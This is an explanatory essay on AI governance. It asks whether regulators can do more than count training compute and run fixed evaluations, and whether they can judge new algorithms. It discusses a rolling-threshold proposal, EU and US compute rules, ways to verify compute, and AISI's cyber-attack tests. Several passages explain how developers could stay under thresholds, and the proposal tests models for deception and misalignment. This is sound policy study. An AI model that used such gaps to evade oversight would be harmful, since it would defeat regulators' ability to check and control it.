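# Whether AI regulators can judge new algorithms or only count compute and run set tests

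## The claim and the three jobs it compares

Many plans for overseeing the most capable AI models give a public regulator two jobs. The regulator counts the computing power, or compute, that a company uses to train a model, and tests the model after training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe regulators in the United States and the European Union using training compute to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and they argue that no other measure currently does this better. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, want such a threshold to act as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny. But AI also improves because researchers find better methods, which can give a modest training run the abilities that once took an enormous one. Someone would have to notice when that happens and decide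 whether the new method needs review.

A writer who goes by Larks, and who had written a yearly review of AI safety organisations for six years, expressed the doubt about that job in a short exchange on the internet forum LessWrong. On 12 January 2025 Larks posted *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, and a reader disagreed with it sharply. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Larks took part of the complaint to be that the plan did not directly address better algorithms, especially ones that work on small amounts of compute. Larks agreed, and gave the reason as "skepticism about regulatory competence". Larks thought regulators could control total compute and evaluate particular models against tests settled beforehand, but was less sure of trusting them to determine that "this is a new algorithmic advance, we need to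 evaluate it".

Larks made this remark in a comment thread and offered no case or data for it. It contains two assertions, either of which could be wrong. Larks stated the one about counting and testing fairly confidently and the one about judging what is new hesitantly.

### Compute, training runs, evaluations, algorithms

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers. These numbers are set in a training run, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjusts the numbers slightly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that "compute" can mean the hardware that does this or the amount of calculation. A limit on the size of a training run concerns the amount. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional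 part.

An evaluation tests the model itself. Examiners give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and score what it does. If they chose the tasks, the procedure and the pass mark before seeing the model, running the evaluation only requires following instructions.

An algorithm is a series of steps for getting something done. Suppose someone wants to find a word in a 1,000-page dictionary. They could start at page one and turn every page, which might take 1,000 looks. Or they could open the book in the middle, see which half the word must be in, open that half in the middle, and so on, which takes at most ten looks, a hundredth as many. An inspector who only counted page-turns would wrongly conclude that the second reader had made much less progress. AI researchers look for similarly efficient ways to build, train or run a model, so that it reaches the same ability with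 fewer operations, or greater ability with the same number.

### A calendar for training runs

Under Larks's plan, every company training cutting-edge models would follow one yearly schedule. Larks meant this to keep most of the benefits of open competition while giving safety researchers some of the thinking time a pause would bring.

1. Each company files a plan with the regulator in advance. It sets out how the company expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the run.
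2. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, measured in FLOP or perhaps in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and companies start training the models in their plans.
3. Companies submit their models. The regulator treats all those that arrive by 30 June as arriving together, so nobody gains by cutting corners to finish in a month. Later ones wait their turn.
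4. The regulator tests the models with a set of evaluations that it keeps updating and may keep partly secret. Outsiders, including competitors, might get limited access to try to provoke unsafe behaviour.
5. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale the models that behaved as expected and passed without signs of deception, unsafe behaviour or misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend).

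Researchers then have a year to study the approved models and build new tests from them. If no model passes, the next increase in size waits until one does. Once a size is two or three generations old, anyone may train models of that size without oversight. Larks wanted this last rule partly to protect companies from the regulator, which could then at worst delay them.

A regulator could follow this whole calendar without asking how any model works. It compares a number with a ceiling and later runs its tests, and the procedure stays the same even if a company invents an entirely new way of training in the meantime. Here counting comes before testing, although politicians have sometimes treated the two as alternatives. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on an evaluation of its actual risks.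 Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called the backlash against thresholds ill-advised, arguing that thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

Larks states two assumptions that the plan needs. The first is that people can measure compute fairly objectively, even if the exact metric changes over the years. The second is that AI progresses continuously enough that tests designed around models at one level also work well for models at the next. This second assumption seems to leave regulators with the problem of judging new algorithms. If a new method produces a model well past the next level, last year's tests may no longer fit it, and the regulator would have to recognise that something unusual had happened to know that its tests were out of date.

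Testing also takes more judgment than the calendar suggests, because somebody must write the tests and decide whether a model "behaved as expected". *The current state of RSPs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the dangerous capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. According to the post, good tests for such capabilities are hard to design in advance even when everyone knows which capabilities are dangerous. In a thought experiment named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the post imagines that another company adopts the policy and puts someone in charge of it who thinks the safety worries are mostly nonsense. It concludes that nobody knows how to write a policy that would still work, short of making it extremely conservative. A ceiling on FLOP comes much closer, because a sceptic can compare two numbers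 as well as a believer can. Tests fall between such a policy and a FLOP ceiling, depending on how much their designers settled beforehand.

### Why a ceiling suits compute and not methods

Larks thought that someone with "less libertarian priors" might try to apply the same calendar to algorithms, but expected it to work less well because algorithms lack "the cardinal structure of compute size".

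A quantity has cardinal structure when one can say how much more of it one thing has than another. Compute has this structure, since a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice the size of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator can therefore put a ceiling on runs, triple it in January, and work out which sizes are two generations old. It can't do this arithmetic with algorithms. If one company finds a better way to pass information between the parts of a network and another finds a better way to score a model's answers during training, there is no scale on which one method is further along than the other. It is hard to see what it would mean to allow algorithms up to a certain point this year and a little further the next.

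People can still measure an algorithm afterwards by how much compute it saves for the same result, as with the dictionary. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a related measure for sudden leaps: how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. By that measure, the leap in chess programs in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. But AI Impacts needed a record of results to work that out, and had to use judgement in extrapolating the earlier trend. A company can estimate the compute in a planned run before it starts, from the number of chips and hours, but it has to run experiments to measure what a new method saves, and those may be the experiments a regulator would have liked to hear about first.

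Larks has two reasons for the same doubt, and they suggest different remedies. A government could try to improve its regulators if they are not good enough. But if methods have no scale on which to set a ceiling, even a regulator staffed with the best researchers in the field would have to judge each method individually as it appeared, and could not set ceilings on a schedule.

### What the commenters objected to

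Larks had already conceded in the post's list of problems that the plan does not deal with risks from models trained on far less compute than the leading ones, and that variants which did would "require a lot more regulatory capabilities". Larks also asks there whether a plan that makes "leaps of algorithmic genius" the driver of progress makes sudden jumps more likely. It could, because when no company may train a larger model until January, the way to get ahead is to do more with the current size.

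Larks saw some good in that. The plan is supposed to favour theoretical understanding over blind experiment, because companies that understand their models will predict them better and progress of this sort is probably safer. A commenter called sudden algorithmic progress their "biggest worry" and thought it becomes almost certain as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter argued that a company close to such a discovery would have reason to press on even if it never meant to submit the model for approval. It would at least have a model that did existing tasks with 10 to 100 times fewer resources, and it would be tempted to use that model internally.

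The commenter gave no argument for "almost certain" and no source for the range. Still, the scenario exposes a weakness in the plan. Larks expects companies to comply because a cutting-edge run is so expensive that it would be foolish to do one and then be unable to sell the model in the United States. If the run cost a hundredth as much, companies would have much less reason to comply. The run might also fall within the old sizes that nobody oversees.

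One reply cited Sky-T1, a reasoning model, as recent evidence that compute thresholds are unreliable; *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a similar worry about models that gain ability by reasoning longer when they answer. Another commenter shared the low opinion of regulators and had no faith in present governments to enforce anything much more complex than compute limits and chip export controls, but concluded instead that the world needs new institutions alongside governments. An example was voluntary contracts under which parties inspect one another, using AI inspectors and technology that protects their secrets. Another concern was that a regulator with the power to withhold approval might never give it, because any model close to superintelligence would be at least somewhat dangerous. Larks hoped that a published timetable and a record of approvals would make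 that less likely.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether methods improve in small steps or in large jumps. A regulator that tests the leading models each year will see most of the effects of small steps without knowing what caused them. But if a large jump comes from training runs that use little compute, the regulator may see nothing until the model is already in use.

### Four things competence can mean

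"Regulatory competence" covers several abilities, and a regulator can have some without the others. For example, it might have a company's code but employ nobody who can read it. The safeguards in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* suggest dividing regulatory competence into information, expertise, speed and legal authority.

Information is what the regulator knows about a company's work, which in the plan comes from filings made before training. To enforce a size limit, the regulator needs a reliable figure for the size of each run, and to test a model, it needs access to the model. A new method is harder to discover because it may exist only in code and internal notes until the company uses it in a large run. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would give AI-based evaluators read-only access to the code, training runs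 and research notes of every leading laboratory. Asking companies for their own assessments is less intrusive, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which gathered experts' opinions, warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or accidentally, and so stay below a threshold.

Expertise is the ability to understand that information. Larks stresses technical competence and suggests the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees parts of the American energy industry, as possible models. But regulators can't fill every gap in their knowledge by hiring. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reports a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk, and when the whole field lacks a method, a regulator's ignorance is little evidence about the abilities of regulators in particular.

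Speed matters because a correct answer can come too late. Larks wants the regulator to stick to its timetable and allows it six months for testing. The regulator can take that long because no company may exceed the size limit while it works. But nothing stops companies from changing their methods during that time. A company may use a new method in any run the limit already allows, even one that starts the next day.

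Legal authority is the power to demand information, open a review and stop something. A law whose duties begin at a certain number of FLOP gives a regulator no power under that law over a smaller run, however worried its staff may be. Larks would deliberately keep the authority narrow, so the regulator could not judge a model's politics and would have no say in how people used a model after approval. To judge new algorithms, it would need wide access to companies' research and wide discretion over how to respond. A libertarian might object to both even if the regulator's staff were excellent, so evidence about how well regulators perform cannot settle that part of the disagreement.

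## Counting the compute used to train a model

Larks was fairly confident that regulators could control compute, and the physical scale of training supports this view. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which fill a building and draw a great deal of electricity for weeks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes three properties of compute from earlier work by Sastry, Heim and their colleagues: outsiders can detect it, governments can limit access to it by restricting sales of advanced chips, and anyone can quantify it. Algorithms are harder to control because a researcher can leave one company with a better training method in their head and be using it at another within days.

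A regulator can also know how much compute a model will use before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is on sale. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules will generally get a less capable model if its methods stay the same.

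Even an exact count of training compute gives a regulator only a rough idea of what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls smoothly as compute rises, a relationship called a scaling law. But particular abilities can appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a nearly correct answer usually gets no credit.

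### A worked example

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second, does 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about 1,800 years for the training run described below, which is why companies use thousands of chips at once.

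The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total, one starting from the model and the other from the hardware. Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

Starting from the model, the formula is

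C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes four more. For this model,

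6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Starting from the hardware, the formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so U is well below 100%. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the 989 trillion the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40% utilisation. Together they do 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations each second. Dividing 1.8 × 10²⁵ by that gives 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days.

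The two methods use different facts, so each is a check on the other. If the company said it had trained this model on these chips in 20 days, at least one of its figures would be wrong, because the chips would need almost 21 days even at 100% utilisation.

The Commission's short formula is for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token, and it defines P as the total number of parameters. It overstates the compute for models that send each token through only part of the network. If this model had a trillion parameters but used 200 billion for any given token, the compute would still be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵. The Commission's more general method avoids this mistake by multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Numerical precision can also cause errors. Chips can do more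 operations per second if they keep fewer digits of each number, but the Commission counts every operation equally, so the company has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained at.

The Commission accepts any method that is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For this run, that means a true figure between about 1.3 and 2.3 × 10²⁵. The margin only affects the legal outcome for runs close to a threshold. Heim and Koessler think the details of measurement are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it increases by 30% in a little over two months.

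A compute limit also avoids the need for separate limits on model size and data. Among the small models the European Commission uses as examples, one has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its makers trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. A ranking by parameters alone would put the first model higher.

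### The thresholds in law

Legislatures have attached duties to several different amounts of training compute.

| Where | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, general-purpose model | 10²³, as an indication | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| European Union, model presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, assessment and reduction of risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
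| California | 10²⁶ | A public report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Safety duties for developers of frontier models |

The example run is 1.8 times the European threshold for systemic risk and less than a fifth of the American ones. The same 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ on the 29th day and need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶. A company could therefore have to give the European Commission an evaluation of this model but have no obligations under California's frontier law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

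In Europe, a company may have to give notice before it starts training a model. The European Commission reasons that companies have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate their compute before starting. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the company must still keep count during training in case it runs longer than planned. In the notice, the company gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.

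A model that crosses the line is presumed to match the most advanced models, but the company can contest this. The company bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument, and safeguards it has added don't count in its favour. The Commission strongly advises companies to support their argument with details including the model's architecture and training techniques. Officials may therefore end up judging how a company built a particular model, even though the European rule starts from a number. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the line if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

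Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Counting the compute for each model would still be easy, but the evaluations and arguments that follow take much more time and could add up to a lot of work.

### Which operations belong to the model

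The worked example assumes that a single run takes a model from untrained to finished. Companies rarely train models this way, and Heim and Koessler found no agreed standard for measuring training compute when they wrote, nor did Pistillo and colleagues. The European Commission has issued guidelines that settle many of the hard cases. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will use them to enforce the law. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any operation that directly helped to update its parameters.

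After the main training run, called pre-training, companies fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more specialised material. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Companies and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total. The Commission includes fine-tuning, and treats everything the company does to the model after pre-training begins, even after release, as part of the same model's life. California also counts fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

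Whether a regulator counts the compute used after pre-training can decide a close case. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training is below the European threshold, and another 14% takes it just over. The argument that later training adds only a small percentage also relies on habits that companies can change. If a company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a count of pre-training alone would miss half the total. I think most readers would agree that the Commission's rule of including later training is better, but it does not solve a problem that Heim and Koessler themselves raise. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Even when the operations used for these improvements are counted, the total may rise by only 1% while the model improves as if the total had risen fivefold.

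**Synthetic data.** Companies also train models on text that other models have written. Under the European Commission's rules, a company that keeps such text private must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples the company threw away. If the company generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

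Generating training text with a model can take a lot of compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, since the parameters don't have to be adjusted afterwards. Generating a trillion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, around 2% of the example run. If the company keeps only one token in ten and still wants a trillion, it uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22%. But the company need not count this compute if the text is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text. Publishing a data set could therefore lower a model's official compute without changing the model.

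Before a large run, researchers try out many ideas on smaller ones. The Commission excludes compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the company discards. Companies may also leave out the compute for safety tests and for separate models that score answers during training.

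This is a sensible way to measure one model, because otherwise a company would have to decide how much of five years' research belonged to each product. But it leaves out the work that matters most to a regulator worried about new algorithms. A company could use 10²⁵ FLOP to find a training method that halves the compute needed for every later run, and none of it would appear in the count for the model that used the method. The wording is also hard to apply when an AI system runs the experiments and works out the lesson itself, because it is hard to say that a human learnt it.

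A company that starts from existing parameters instead of random ones, or averages the parameters of several models, has to include the compute used to produce those parameters. If an existing model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the company adds another 4 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the company instead uses distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs, it can leave out the compute that trained the older model.

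The rule changes again when a different company modifies the model. The European Commission normally regards that company as responsible for a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 1.8 × 10²⁵ model, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 17 days on the same 10,000 chips. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be that large. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning, regardless of how much compute the original used.

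These decisions are debatable, but a company can follow them, and two accountants with the same records should get similar answers. The result is harder to check, though, because several of the decisions depend on what an operation was for. The same chips might train the final model in the morning, test it in the afternoon and try out an unrelated idea overnight, and only the morning's work counts.

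### Who can check the figure

The company that trains a model also reports how much compute it used. Ansari compared the European law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that none gave authorities an independent technical way to confirm a compute figure or to confirm that a company had disclosed all its large training runs.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office, which oversees these companies, sent the first formal requests that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.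 According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

The threat of a fine deters companies from lying only if someone might discover the lie. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That is probably enough people to check the arithmetic in a few dozen notices, but it is not many to go through the internal records of every company that sends one, especially as the unit also has to evaluate models.

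#### Cloud bills

Outside records would help, and some already exist. For billing, companies that rent out computing power record how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, and how long they are used. Ansari rates these records as usable now.

For the example run, the bill would show 10,000 chips for 52 days, or 12.5 million chip-hours. The chip's peak speed is public, so utilisation is the only unknown in the hardware formula. It can't exceed 100%, so the run can't have used more than 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the bill alone, an inspector would know that the model was below California's threshold. To claim that the model was also below the European threshold, the company would have to say that its chips averaged less than 22% of their peak speed. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, so the inspector would know to ask for an explanation, though there might be an innocent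 one.

Suppliers' bills are less useful when a company splits its work between them. If it rented half the chips from one supplier and half from another, each would see about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of real work, just under the European threshold, unless they shared their records. Many proposals would require suppliers to verify the identity of their large customers, as banks do. Ansari describes a version by Egan and Heim in which suppliers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would also require suppliers to coordinate. A company that trains in its own data centre has no supplier for a regulator to ask.

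#### Electricity and computing patterns

Power use is harder to hide. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The 10,000 chips in the example, at 700 watts each, would use roughly 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling. Data centres already meter their electricity, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared site. But climate simulations and other heavy scientific computing also draw steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would mistake such work for AI training. An electricity reading might therefore justify a visit, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

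Software can help identify AI training from patterns in network traffic, memory use and power. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when operators were not trying to fool them. Accuracy falls when the work is spread over several suppliers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on companies that disguise their training as something else.

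#### Meters on the chip

The most direct check would be a counter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but engineers added its counters to find faults, and anyone with access to the chip's basic software can reach them. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company. For cases where the regulator trusts the company less, Ansari describes a design by Petrie that puts up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, and they would stop the chip when its allowance ran out. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world to monitor every instruction.

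No working prototypes of the meter exist, according to one assessment Ansari cites. Another estimates that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the meter. If work started today, the meter would therefore become widespread in about 2032 at the earliest. It would also count operations without recording their purpose, so the company would still have to say which ones went into the model, and an inspector would have to decide whether to believe the company.

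How reliable these checks are depends on who might be lying. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies from criminal groups and hostile states, and argues that inspectors should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. A large company with shareholders, hundreds of engineers who know about the run and a supplier with copies of the bills would take a serious risk by reporting only a tenth of the compute it used. It could much more easily leave out 20% by calling some of the training an experiment. Today's checks would be much too weak for a treaty between rival governments.

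Larks's confidence therefore looks reasonable for large, known training runs by companies under an effective legal system. A regulator can expect to learn roughly how large these runs are, and can catch a gross lie if it checks the records. It has less reason to be confident about runs nobody has reported to it.

### One run and a company's whole compute

Larks spoke of controlling "total compute", which could mean the total in one training run or everything a company uses. The calendar in Larks's plan limits the size of each run. Existing laws also mostly treat each model separately, and "cumulative" in the European law refers to the stages of making one model.

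At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the example could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to train twelve models at just under 10²⁵ FLOP each. The company could therefore use more compute in total than California's threshold without any of its models reaching even Europe's. It could also run only small experiments all year. European law excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

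In some ways a company's total compute would be easier to check than the size of a training run. An inspector could count chips, look up their peak speed and read the electricity meter, without having to ask what each operation was for. Similarly, the revoked American order required companies to report large computing clusters as well as training runs above a threshold. It defined these clusters as having fast connections between machines and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The example cluster, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have been a tenth of that size. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% utilisation, could finish the example run in a little over five days.

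But the total combines activities that a regulator would want to count separately. Pistillo and colleagues note that once a model has hundreds of millions of users, the compute used to answer them can eventually exceed the compute used to train it by several orders of magnitude. A company with a popular chatbot and few new ideas could therefore have a much higher total than a small laboratory that used all its compute to look for better algorithms.

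## Running tests fixed in advance

A test can measure what a model can do more directly than a count of its compute can. Larks also trusted regulators to run tests, provided somebody settled them beforehand. Some of this work is as routine as supervising a school exam, but somebody has to write the tests, and in 2026 models became too capable for several good ones within months.

### From a danger to a decision

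Testing a model takes seven steps: choosing a danger, writing tasks, setting a pass mark, getting access to the model, drawing out its best performance, scoring the results and deciding how to act on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published enough about its hacking tests to show how much judgement each step needs.

Choosing which danger to test for takes a good deal of judgment, because nobody has a list of every harm a model might cause. One danger AISI chose is an AI system taking over a company's computer network without human help.

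Writing the tasks also takes experts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attacker has to string together dozens of actions across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", for models to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

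Next comes the pass mark, which for a dangerous ability is the score at which a regulator starts to worry. Suppose a regulator had written that a model is dangerous if it can finish "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether this counts as "can" depends on the attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

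1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If the defenders would shut the attacker out after one failure, the attacker's chance of success is only 30%. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. With three successes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A regulator could settle this beforehand by writing "three successes in ten attempts" into a rule, but it would need to know something about attackers to choose that threshold well.

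Examiners need a contract or a law more than expertise to get access to a model. They still have to ask for the right version, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may score badly on a hacking test even if it is good at hacking.

It is hard to draw out a model's best performance. Models can work on a problem for longer if examiners let them read and write more tokens, and they do better with a good scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more. For its narrower hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, which makes results comparable across years but understates what the newest models can do. A fixed budget makes testing routine, but an examiner who wants to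 know the most harm a model could do has to keep looking for better ways to run it, with no clear point at which to stop. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a leading safety institute has warned that cheaper evaluations could lead policymakers to underestimate models.

Running and scoring the tasks is mostly routine, since a model has either retrieved the flag or not, but deciding what the results mean may not be. Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5, on whether it could help make chemical and biological weapons, and judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons of these kinds. But Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator with the same results would have had the same difficulty, even if it had fixed every task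 a year earlier.

Fixing tests in advance therefore moves much of the judgement to a time before the regulator faces a finished model, an impatient company and a deadline. That is an advantage, but the regulator still needs experts to make those judgements.

### What public bodies do now

AISI tests models before and after release, and companies take part voluntarily. In October 2025, a British minister said in a written answer that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

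AISI has two larger simulated networks. The second, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI's results for models it tested in the first half of 2026, some of which come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, show how quickly scores rose.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
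| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Counting only complete attacks misses some of the progress. Opus 4.6 never finished but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Failures can also be misleading. On "Cooling Tower", that first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computing part of the network, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

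The two versions of Mythos Preview also create a problem for any system of approvals. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 is weak evidence, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. But the later version also finished a network that no model had finished before, and AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can noticeably change its estimates. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the later version. A regulator that approved "Mythos Preview" after testing the first version would have based its approval on a weaker model than the one in use.

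The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* announced agreements that let CAISI test the three companies' models before release and study them afterwards. According to MeriTalk, CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. Companies frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

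These numbers show that governments can get hold of models and test them, but not how good the tests are or whether officials made the right decisions afterwards. AISI at least publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to criticise them.

### Thirty days and a secret threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires officials to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to choose a level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Tom's Hardware reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

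The 30 days come before release to selected partners, which may be some time before public release. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". The firm also expects that developers will have to ask the government whether the order covers their models, because they can't see the benchmark. The order rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence.

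In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably examine such models before release, but objects that the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret, including the criteria for which models it covers. She adds that OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies extending them and what happens when they run out. Soon after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy suggests following the old encryption export rules, which stated publicly how strong a product's encryption could be before controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

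Larks also wanted parts of the tests kept secret, with good reason, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. But a secret pass mark is much harder to defend, because nobody outside the government can tell whether officials chose it before or after they saw the model. The order may have produced an excellent fixed test or a series of case-by-case decisions made under pressure, so it offers little evidence for or against Larks's claim.

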